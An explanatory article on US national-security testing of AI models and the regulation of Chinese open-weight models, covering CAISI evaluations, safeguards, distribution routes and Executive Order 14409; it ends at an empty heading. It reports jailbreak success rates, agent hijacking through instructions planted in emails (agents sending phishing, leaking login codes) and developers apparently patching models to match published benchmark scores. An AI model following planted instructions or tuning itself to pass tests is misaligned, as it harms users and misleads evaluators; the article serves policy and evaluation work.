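# US national-security standards for AI models and the regulation of foreign models with weaker safeguards

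## Background: model safeguards, and how foreign models reach American users

National-security standards for AI models are the tests, promises and rules a government uses to try to stop them from helping someone break into a computer network or build a biological weapon. The United States applies these standards mainly to companies in the country. But Americans also use many foreign models, chiefly Chinese ones, whose developers the US government mostly cannot regulate.

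In February 2026, the American company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which users can reach only through servers that Anthropic or its partners run. In June, Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 as a set of files that anyone can download. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's office for testing AI models, found the two models similar in cyber ability, roughly the skill of finding and exploiting flaws in software.

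The US government can ask to test Anthropic's models. The company has agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, access to major new models before and after their release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government has no such arrangement with Z.ai. CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 by downloading it from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and running it on its own servers. By then anyone else could do the same, so a bad result might warn buyers but could not delay the release. Z.ai is on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to which US exports need a licence, as the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) point out. But the listing only restricts exports to Z.ai, so it does not stop the company from giving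 its models to Americans.

### Frontier models and "equal ability"

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. CAISI applies the term separately to each country, counting a model as frontier if it outperforms every earlier model from that country's developers. A Chinese model can therefore qualify as frontier while being less capable than the best American models. Capability lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in an American model and its appearance in a foreign or open-weight one. For GLM-5.2, the lag was about four months in cyber tasks and six months overall, since its general ability matched that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

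Many policy arguments rely on this number, which CAISI calculates using item response theory, a method borrowed from school examinations. Each model *i* gets one ability score, θᵢ, and each test task *j* gets one difficulty score, δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability equals difficulty. CAISI fits all the scores at once to the record of which models solved which tasks, then rescales the abilities so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten.

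CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, and gave it 800 points, compared with 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about fourteen times those of DeepSeek's model. If DeepSeek's model would solve a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

A single score can hide large differences between skills. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 90% of a set of graduate-level science questions, against 96% for GPT-5.5, but solved only an estimated 32% of a set of hacking challenges, against 71%. Whether two models count as equally able also depends on which tests are used. On the tests DeepSeek chose, its model matched American models about two months old, but on CAISI's selection, which included tests that developers had not seen, it matched one about eight months old.

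Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, is one suspected reason the lag is not longer. The two House committees write that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest outputs from American models. The evidence is thinner for GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security firm Graphistry suggested the model may be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and a later Claude model, and that Z.ai did not answer a request for comment.

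### Two layers of safeguards

Safeguards are measures that make a model refuse dangerous requests or that block those requests. Some are trained into the model, so that it declines, say, a request for help with breaking into a hospital's network. CAISI calls these model-level safeguards. Others, which CAISI calls system-level safeguards, are separate programs, often small AI classifiers, that read the user's request or the model's answer and stop the exchange if they detect a forbidden subject. When the model is copied to another computer, the trained refusals go with it, but the filters stay on the server where they were installed.

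CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 give some idea of what trained refusals do without filters. The testers gave the model 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose. It refused most of them, even when the testers added publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to talk a model out of refusing. They then gave it ten tasks that stated no malicious purpose but required it to build an exploit (a working program that takes advantage of a software flaw) over many steps, and it refused none of them. Security engineers build exploits to check their own defences, so asking for one doesn't by itself show malice, and a refusal that depends on stated malice won't be triggered.

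GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI ran the American models with their filters on, as the public gets them, and GLM-5.2 with no filters, as a private user would run it. The gap therefore reflects each model's protection in ordinary use and does not measure how much better one company trains its models to refuse than another.

Filters can serve purposes other than safety. Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, ran DeepSeek and Alibaba Qwen models both locally and on cloud platforms, and found them notably more candid when run locally, according to Recode China AI's *Chinese Open-Source LLMs Are Winning Silicon Valley*. Filtering on the platforms seems to account for the difference. But some political content is in the models themselves, so changing servers won't remove it. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*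 notes that a locally run Chinese model may still deny the Tiananmen Square massacre.

### Open-weight and closed models

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training produces and that determine how the model responds. Developers of closed models keep the weights private and let users send requests to their own or a partner's servers. Developers of open-weight models, which newspapers often call "open-source", publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. Anyone who runs downloaded weights on their own machines can get around the safeguards trained into the model, whether it is American or Chinese.

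The House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026) describes open-weight models as lacking guardrails, but CAISI's results don't support that. GLM-5.2 has guardrails, though they have large gaps and users can keep or remove them.

The same committee acknowledges that American companies want these models because they perform competitively, cost less, allow more customization and reduce dependence on a handful of suppliers. But they are not always cheaper. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the cheapest American model of similar ability, and found that the Chinese model cost less on five of seven tests, ranging from 53% less expensive to 41% more.

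Openness and foreign origin are different properties, but people often confuse them because they so often coincide. Most Chinese developers publish their models' weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their frontier models private. But Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia signed an open letter supporting open models in July (Fortune, 2026), and *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes China as moving toward requiring its most capable models to be closed. A law about Chinese models would therefore cover a different set of models than a law about open-weight models, and the overlap could shrink.

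An open-weight developer has as much control over its model as any other developer until it publishes the weights. Z.ai chose to use that control in August 2026 with GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, and The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reported that it delayed the release by two weeks for more safety testing. US regulators cannot directly control a Chinese lab's release of weights, as Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* noted when the Chinese company Moonshot was about to publish its Kimi K3 model. A later ban would not remove the copies that people had already downloaded.

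### Standards, commitments, purchasing conditions and law

People in this debate use the word "standard" for instruments that differ widely in how binding they are. For example, NIST could write a test of whether a model would help an unskilled person attack a power company, and set a pass mark. That would be a technical standard, and nobody would have to follow it, since NIST has no power to make its guidelines binding. A developer could then promise to run the test before each release. That would be a voluntary commitment, which covers only the companies that make it. NIST's access agreements are of this type, and so is the pre-release review that Executive Order 14409 set up in June 2026. The Congressional Research Service sees a possible gap in that review if major developers decline to take part.

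A federal department could also refuse to buy software that relies on a model that failed the test. This condition would bind suppliers by contract, and a company could avoid it by not selling to the government. Governments also restrict their own use of models. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that a Department of Homeland Security order has excluded DeepSeek from the systems of federal civilian agencies. A private bank may still run DeepSeek's models. Only a binding rule, from Congress or an agency it has empowered, applies to people who neither agreed to it nor sought a government contract. In 2024, for example, the Commerce Department prohibited the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software under its powers over information and communications technology and services (the ICTS rules), which cover technology from companies under a foreign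 adversary's control.

Guidance can later become a requirement. NIST's Special Publication 800-171 began as guidance on protecting sensitive but unclassified government information, and defence contractors must now follow it under their contracts. Just Security expects that a standard for testing models could follow a similar path, with cloud companies and large buyers adopting it first and federal procurement later.

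The definitions are also less clear-cut in practice. MacCarthy argues that US authorities have used export controls to decide which American models the general public may have, and calls the result a de facto licensing regime. If that's right, an American developer that "volunteers" for a review knows that the government has other ways to restrict its models, which a developer in Beijing has much less reason to consider.

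### Four routes to American users

The US government can seldom compel a foreign developer, so most of its power over a foreign model comes from its power over the Americans who handle the model on its way to users. Which Americans those are depends on how the model reaches users.

| Route | Who controls the safeguards | Whom US law can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The foreign company's own app or programming interface | The foreign developer: trained refusals and filters alike | American users, and American firms that route traffic to the service; the developer itself only with difficulty |
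| 2. Weights that the user downloads and runs privately | The user, who starts with the developer's trained refusals and no filters | The user, and American sites that distribute the weights; hardly the copies already in circulation |
| 3. Weights that an American host runs | The host, which can add filters to the developer's trained refusals; customers may add their own | The host and its American customers |
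| 4. An American product built on a foreign or derivative model | The product's maker, together with any host it uses | The maker and the host, if the authorities know what the product contains |

When a foreign company runs a model on its own service, it can tighten or loosen the filters at any time, and it receives whatever users type. An earlier House investigation found that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure linked to a company that the US government has designated a Chinese military company, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. Washington can't inspect the foreign company's servers, but it could use the ICTS rules to bar American firms from routing traffic to them, as Just Security suggests.

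A privately downloaded model runs on the user's own hardware, so data need not go to China. Z.ai offers its newest weights on a Hugging Face page titled *GLM-5.3*. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 for its own tests and needed powerful data-centre chips to run it, so the largest models suit organizations better than hobbyists. Smaller models need much less computing power. This route is the hardest of the four for law enforcement because there is no register of who holds a copy. American law still applies to an American who uses a model to commit a crime, and Congress could impose duties on sites such as Hugging Face.

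Many companies prefer to pay a host, which is a company that runs another developer's model on its own computers and sells access. Among the payments firm Ramp's business customers that spend money on AI, the share paying for model-serving platforms rose from 4.5% in January 2026 to 6.1% in July, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). The figure is only a rough guide to the use of Chinese models, because these platforms also serve American open-weight models.

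Hosts are well placed to add filters and are firmly within American jurisdiction, but they may not check the models they host. Microsoft once said that it had tested DeepSeek's R1 model before offering it. Just Security found that Microsoft now states in its documentation that models it does not sell directly, including Chinese open-weight ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and leaves customers to assess their safety. The foreign developer may also keep some influence over hosted models through its licence. The two House committees report that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

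The last route is the least visible to the user. In March 2026, Anysphere, the American company that makes the coding tool Cursor, launched a model called Composer 2. After reports that Composer 2 was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, Moonshot confirmed this in a public statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), and added that Cursor had used Kimi through the American host Fireworks under a commercial agreement. Composer 2 is a derivative model, one made by further training or altering another model. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reported that about a quarter of the computing that went into Composer 2 came from the Kimi base and the rest from Cursor's own training.

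A good deal of regulation could depend on whether that makes Composer 2 a Chinese model, and the arithmetic isn't enough to decide that. Anysphere is at least easy to find and question. The committees worry more about models that pass through several parties, since anyone can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

Regulators also cannot determine what a derivative can do by testing the original model. GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every improvement to later training. Z.ai reports that this training more than doubled the model's scores on exploitation tests and that the model's hacking ability grew faster than the company had expected.

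## 2023 to 2025: voluntary testing at home and the first tests of Chinese models

CAISI began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up inside NIST after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The White House had already secured voluntary safety commitments from leading American developers that year, and the institute was to supply the tests. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it early access to their major new models. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says the institute would study the models' abilities and risks, then work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. In December 2024 the two institutes published a joint pre-release test of OpenAI's o1 model.

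The agreements were not legally binding (Jackson 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), and the announced terms gave the institute no power to stop a release. Google, Microsoft and xAI later made agreements too, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that the weakness remains because neither the developers nor the rest of the federal government has to listen to the office.

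President Trump revoked Biden's order in his first weeks back in office, according to CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that national security had been used for too long as an excuse for "censorship and regulations". CAISI would continue much of the institute's work, including making voluntary agreements with developers and running unclassified tests for what Lutnick called demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

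The bigger change concerned foreign models. Lutnick told CAISI to compare the capabilities of American and "adversary" AI systems, track how widely people adopt foreign ones, and look for security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" in them, including backdoors, which are hidden behaviours planted in a system for later misuse. He also told CAISI to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and to help the United States dominate international AI standards, which meant the office was supposed to both judge Chinese models and promote their American competitors.

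Trump's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. It directed CAISI to study Chinese frontier models, including whether they repeat Chinese Communist Party talking points, and to publish its evaluations (South China Morning Post, *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report*, 2025). The plan also called for stricter enforcement of export controls on AI computing and closer coordination with allies, according to *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

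### Why DeepSeek-R1 mattered

By the time of the Action Plan, DeepSeek had shown that testing only a few American firms' models wouldn't be enough. In January 2025 it published the weights of R1, which performed nearly as well as the best closed American models and cost much less to develop, according to an analysis summarized by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. DeepSeek managed this despite American restrictions on exports of advanced chips. The cost advantage is hard to measure because American companies have never disclosed figures comparable to the $5.6 million DeepSeek gave for training V3, the model underneath R1, according to a Just Security article on DeepSeek's costs.

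The voluntary system had depended on the developer at every step. An American company would hand over a model early, hear what the testers found, fix what it could, and keep the model on servers where it could add filters or withdraw access. DeepSeek had no agreement with the institute and published R1's weights, so the institute could not count on any of these steps.

DeepSeek R1's safeguards were also weak. The network-equipment company Cisco ran an automatic jailbreaking program on 50 harmful prompts from HarmBench, a public test set covering subjects such as cybercrime and chemical weapons. SecurityWeek reported that every attempt succeeded against R1, compared with 26% against OpenAI's o1. The success rate against the other models ranged from 36% to 96%, so at least one of them was almost as easy to jailbreak as R1.

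Researchers were slow to adjust. Remler complains that many of the most rigorous and expensive Western evaluations leave out Chinese systems, citing a February 2026 study of biological risk that tested only models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Leaving them out made some sense when only American companies had models worth worrying about. After R1, it meant that the best-studied models were those whose developers already published safety tests and accepted outside testers.

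### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) described it as the first comprehensive government assessment of DeepSeek against American frontier models. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Of the American models, only gpt-oss is open-weight. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Some were public, and it built others privately with universities and other federal agencies.

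The table gives the percentage of tasks that six of those models solved on some of the tests. The last column is for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI evaluated in November.

| Test | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek R1-0528 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known software flaws) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 26.7 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
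| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 16.7 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 25.4 | 44.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 72.6 | 81.3 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 58.3 | 73.3 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

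NIST said in its summary that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cyber. The 20% is a relative difference. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4 solved 66.7% of tasks and V3.1 solved 54.8%, a gap of 12 percentage points, which means Opus 4 solved 22% more tasks. On Cybench, GPT-5 solved 84% more tasks than V3.1.

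But the American lead was not uniform. V3.1 did better than Opus 4 in mathematics and slightly better in science. Of the tested models that anyone, including hostile people, can download, the most capable at hacking was American. That model, gpt-oss, outscored all three DeepSeek models on both hacking tests.

An AI agent is a model that can take actions, such as reading email or running programs. **Agent hijacking** happens when an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads and the agent follows them instead of its user's request. Suppose an office worker asks an agent to summarize the day's emails, and one of them contains an order to send the worker's password to a stranger. A secure agent writes the summary and ignores the order.

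CAISI used AgentDojo for these tests, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025). AgentDojo is a public framework from researchers at ETH Zurich. It gives an agent mock tools in simulated settings such as an office or a bank, as NIST explained when describing an earlier round of tests. The testers count how often the agent carries out the attacker's task.

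Agents based on R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents based on American frontier models. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials. In one set of tests, V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, while the leading American model produced none, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reported that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for American models.

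People quote the factor of 12 more than any other number from the evaluation, but it depends heavily on how small the American rate is. The login-code result gives a factor of about nine, and the phishing result gives none because the American rate was zero. The rates themselves are more useful. An agent that gives way in a third or half of attempts clearly should not handle a company's email, and a rate of 4% isn't safe either if the attacker can keep trying.

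Not all Chinese models have this weakness. When CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in 2026, publicly available attacks never hijacked it, and NIST judged it probably more robust than other open-weight models.

**Malicious requests.** When CAISI gave the models overtly malicious requests together with a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American reference models. According to Just Security, one DeepSeek model complied with every request in a set seeking help with hacking and online scams, from hijacking webcams to romance-investment fraud, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them.

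Part of the gap between 94% and 8% may come from filters, as in CAISI's later tests of GLM-5.2. CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights. The weights of GPT-5 and Opus 4 are private, so CAISI must have reached those models through a company's servers, where filters may have been running. Better training can probably close some of the gap. Ticong reports that Huawei and Zhejiang University made a version called DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats.

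NIST's list of key findings includes nothing on biological or chemical weapons, although Lutnick had named both as priorities. Remler cites some evidence from other sources. On the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, R1 scored 38.6%, while trained virologists averaged 22.6%. Some Chinese developers' models also lost safeguards when the developers moved to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. On a benchmark of harmful biology questions, refusal rates fell from 98% to 6% for Tencent's Hunyuan models and from 96% to 7% for ByteDance's Doubao models. The rates recovered after public benchmarks exposed the fall, which suggests to Remler that developers were patching their models to match published scores.

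**Political bias.** No standard test for Chinese censorship existed, so CAISI made one. It asked each model 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in English and Mandarin, and compared the answers with a list of Communist Party talking points. A model's score is the average percentage of these points that its answers agree with. For example, an answer that agreed with one of four talking points for a question about Taiwan would score 25%.

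NIST's headline finding was that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. American models scored between 1.4% and 3.6%, according to Remler. R1 scored 9.3% in Chinese but only 0.9% in English, which is below the American range. R1-0528, released four months later, scored 25.7% in Chinese and 15.9% in English. Since CAISI ran the models from their weights, the bias was in the models and not in a filter on DeepSeek's servers.

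Remler concludes that Chinese models become more aligned with the party with each new and better model. CAISI's numbers don't fully support this, and they cover only a short series of models. Scores jumped from R1 to R1-0528 but fell with the later V3.1. Ticong gives V3.1's scores as 12% in Chinese, about half of R1-0528's, and 5% in English, about a third.

**Cost and adoption.** CAISI measured the cost of completing the benchmark tasks, not the price per unit of text. GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than V3.1 at a similar level of performance across 13 benchmarks. DeepSeek's list prices were low, but Ticong explains that retries and extra steps used up much of the saving. Even so, downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000% since January, and V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models. That was about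 25% more than gpt-oss received in its first month.

### Kimi K2 Thinking

Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI published its results on 12 December. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, especially in cyber and mathematics. That description fits Cybench, where both models scored 40.0%. On CVE-Bench, however, Kimi scored 50.5% against V3.1's 36.7%, overtaking gpt-oss. On SMT 2025, a mathematics test, it scored 93.1%, the highest of any model in the comparison, including GPT-5.

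Kimi's censorship depended on the language. Its answers echoed about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, much like R1-0528, but only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. An American using the model in English might therefore never notice the censorship. CAISI had expanded its set of questions since September, so these scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

Few people were using the model yet. A month after release, its downloads from Hugging Face were 10% of R1's at the same point and less than 5% of gpt-oss's. The published evaluation gives no results for hijacking or malicious requests, the two tests on which DeepSeek had done worst, so a company could use it to compare the two Chinese developers' models on mathematics but not on how safe they were to connect to its email.

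### Disputes over the tests

Hartford was the harshest critic of the DeepSeek evaluation, calling it a political hit piece in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. Hartford makes uncensored models and so has a stake in the argument, but several of the objections deserve an answer.

One criticism is that CAISI chose convenient models for comparison. Hartford wanted to see other open models, such as Meta's Llama and those of the French company Mistral, because open models generally have fewer layers of protection than closed ones. Including them might show that weak safeguards are linked to openness rather than to Chinese origin. CAISI also left out xAI's Grok. It did include one American open-weight model, gpt-oss, which Hartford mentions only to say that it is very easy to jailbreak. But one model is a small control group, and Cisco's results suggest that a broader one would have narrowed the gap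 between the American and Chinese models.

Tom's Hardware raised a different problem, which was that DeepSeek had released a newer model, V3.2-Exp, the same week. Any test of a developer that releases models often will have this problem, and it gets worse the longer the results take to publish.

Hartford also objects to private benchmarks because outsiders can't reproduce the results. But developers can train their models on public tests, deliberately or not, and Daily Security Review reports that CAISI found developers' own software engineering scores tended to be optimistic. Keeping some tests secret is a reasonable defence against that, though readers then have to trust CAISI not to choose the tests that suit it. CAISI partly addressed this concern in its 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro by committing to its benchmarks in advance, according to NIST.

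CAISI explained why it compared the cost of V3.1 with that of GPT-5-mini and acknowledged the comparison's limits, so Hartford is wrong to say it gave no method. The better complaint is that people applied the result too broadly. Tom's Hardware, for example, wrote that American models cost around 35% less to operate, but the figure was for one small model. GPT-5-mini is also closed, so a company that wants to run a model on its own machines can't use it instead. CAISI's 2026 cost comparison for DeepSeek V4 Pro showed that the earlier finding no longer held.

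The most serious dispute is about politics. Lutnick announced the results by thanking Trump and declaring that "American AI dominates". Divyansh Kaushik of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies, an expert quoted by Axios, compared the Chinese models to "Huawei on steroids". Hartford replies that CAISI found no backdoors, spyware or theft of data, and that a model running on the user's own computer sends nothing to China. Hartford's view is that CAISI presented ordinary engineering weaknesses and unsurprising Chinese bias as a threat to the nation. CAISI also never tested whether American models favour American positions.

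Hartford is right that the evaluation contains no evidence of sabotage by DeepSeek, but a model can endanger its user without a backdoor. Any criminal who hijacks an agent can make it send them a company's passwords, even if the company runs the model on its own computers. Remler similarly points out that a local copy of DeepSeek keeps both its political bias and its weakness to planted instructions, but this combines two quite different harms. A model that misdescribes Tiananmen may mislead a student, but this has little to do with whether a hospital can safely use it to sort invoices.

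Political bias and security flaws may sometimes be linked. Remler cites a November 2025 report by the security firm CrowdStrike, which found that R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt touched on subjects the party probably considers sensitive. This looks like a side effect of political training, though nobody has established the cause. The finding is a better argument for testing bias and security together than anything in Lutnick's announcement.

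Remler criticizes from the opposite side, arguing that reports of how far Chinese models lag make people complacent, because what matters is whether a model can do a particular dangerous thing. CAISI's own scores support his point, since DeepSeek went from 16.7% on Cybench with R1 to 40.0% with V3.1, all within 2025. An attacker using the newer model gets the full benefit of that improvement, whatever GPT-5 can do.

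Remler also thinks CAISI published too late. As a State Department official, Remler saw the testers evaluate R1 within a week of its release. The results then stayed inside the government for months while Commerce Department leaders failed to decide what to do with them. The public evaluation came out eight months after R1, when downloads had multiplied. A shortage of money doesn't explain why officials delayed publishing finished results, although Transformer puts CAISI's funding for 2026 at only about $15 million, and the UK institute has almost six times as much. Remler believes CAISI could do rapid evaluations if its leaders told it to.

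### The first restrictions on use

Governments began restricting DeepSeek well before CAISI published anything. Texas banned it from state government devices on 31 January 2025, less than two weeks after R1 came out, and New York and Virginia did the same in February. NASA and the US Navy told their staff not to use it, according to CSIS. These measures dealt mainly with the DeepSeek app, which sends whatever users type to servers in China. CAISI later tested downloaded weights, which gave little information about that risk.

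Representative Darin LaHood, a supporter of the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, told Axios that CAISI's evaluation should encourage more bipartisan support for the bill. A ban for the Pentagon came first, in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the annual defence policy law. Trump signed it in December 2025, and it requires the department to keep DeepSeek's AI off its systems and remove any already there.

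The defence act has more force than an instruction to staff because later Pentagon leaders can't withdraw it. But private companies with no defence work could still use DeepSeek's models, and a ban aimed at one developer can easily become outdated. Trump signed the act within a week of CAISI's announcement that the most capable Chinese model now came from Moonshot.

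## April to June 2026: a federal review for American frontier models

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a plan for AI legislation that would have left American companies largely free to build and release what they liked. On 7 April Anthropic announced a model it was unwilling to release to the public. GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* raised the possibility that the model would change the administration's mind, and within two months it had mostly done so.

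Claude Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model that proved very good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic said it had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). Anthropic offered the model only to members of a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026), members included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, which could use the model to look for flaws in their own products before attackers had anything similar.

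Anthropic had held the model back without being ordered to. When it planned to widen access from roughly 50 companies to 120, the White House opposed the plan on security grounds, Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported. By early May, officials were briefing Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a possible executive order. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

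Anthropic was an awkward partner for this because the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after a dispute over the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The White House was now drafting guidance to let agencies use the company's new models despite the label.

### The May agreements

On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes tests before and after a model's release, and joint research. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased.

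Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. If a model with its safeguards in place refuses to write an exploit, testers can't tell whether it could write one for an attacker with a good jailbreak. CAISI can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model itself, but it needs the developer's help with a closed one.

The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, and experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST's announcement refers to "voluntary product improvements" and, like the terms announced in 2024, does not mention any power to delay a release.

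### Executive Order 14409

Trump nearly signed a stronger order. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that an earlier draft proposed a mandatory 90-day review and would have given the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models. Trump scrapped the signing ceremony on 21 May because he worried that the order could weaken America's lead in AI. Companies had argued that compulsory tests would slow them down while their Chinese competitors faced no equivalent.

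That argument is weaker than it sounds, because an American rule could also set conditions for any foreign model that an American company hosts or sells. The order Trump signed on 2 June calls for voluntary cooperation over a shorter period and sets no such conditions.

Section 3 is the core of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the Pentagon's signals-intelligence agency) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, which protects civilian networks) 60 days to build two things.

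One is a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities". The agencies must work out how good at hacking a model must be to count as a **covered frontier model**, and the NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. NIST, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role through the Commerce Department. The threshold covers only hacking, so a model that could walk a novice through making a biological virus would not be covered if its cyber skills were mediocre. Lutnick had, however, listed biological weapons among CAISI's priorities a year earlier.

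The other is a voluntary framework, under which a developer can do the following:

- ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get early access.

The order gives the government access before the trusted partners, who get access before the public, though press reports often describe the process as a 30-day review before public release. The order doesn't specify how long the partners should have access before the public does. Thirty days is the maximum for the government's review, so a developer could comply by offering a week. The order also doesn't describe what should happen if the government finds something alarming late in its review.

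Trusted partners matter because a model that finds security flaws is useful to whoever gets it first. If the partners can patch their systems before the general release, the delay will have made them safer. But the order gives no criteria for choosing partners, and early access to the best model is also commercially valuable. Another part of the order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

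Section 3 ends with a provision that nothing in it authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The provision applies only to "this section", so it doesn't affect whatever powers the government has under other laws, one of which the Commerce Department used ten days later.

Some less noticed parts of the order do more about foreign models than the review does. Section 2 directs agencies to strengthen federal networks and sets up a clearinghouse where government and industry can find software flaws together and distribute patches. Attackers can't exploit a patched flaw, whether they use Claude or a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2. Section 4 directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, regardless of the model's origin. Funding may be a problem, since the Congressional Research Service notes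 that the Treasury did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

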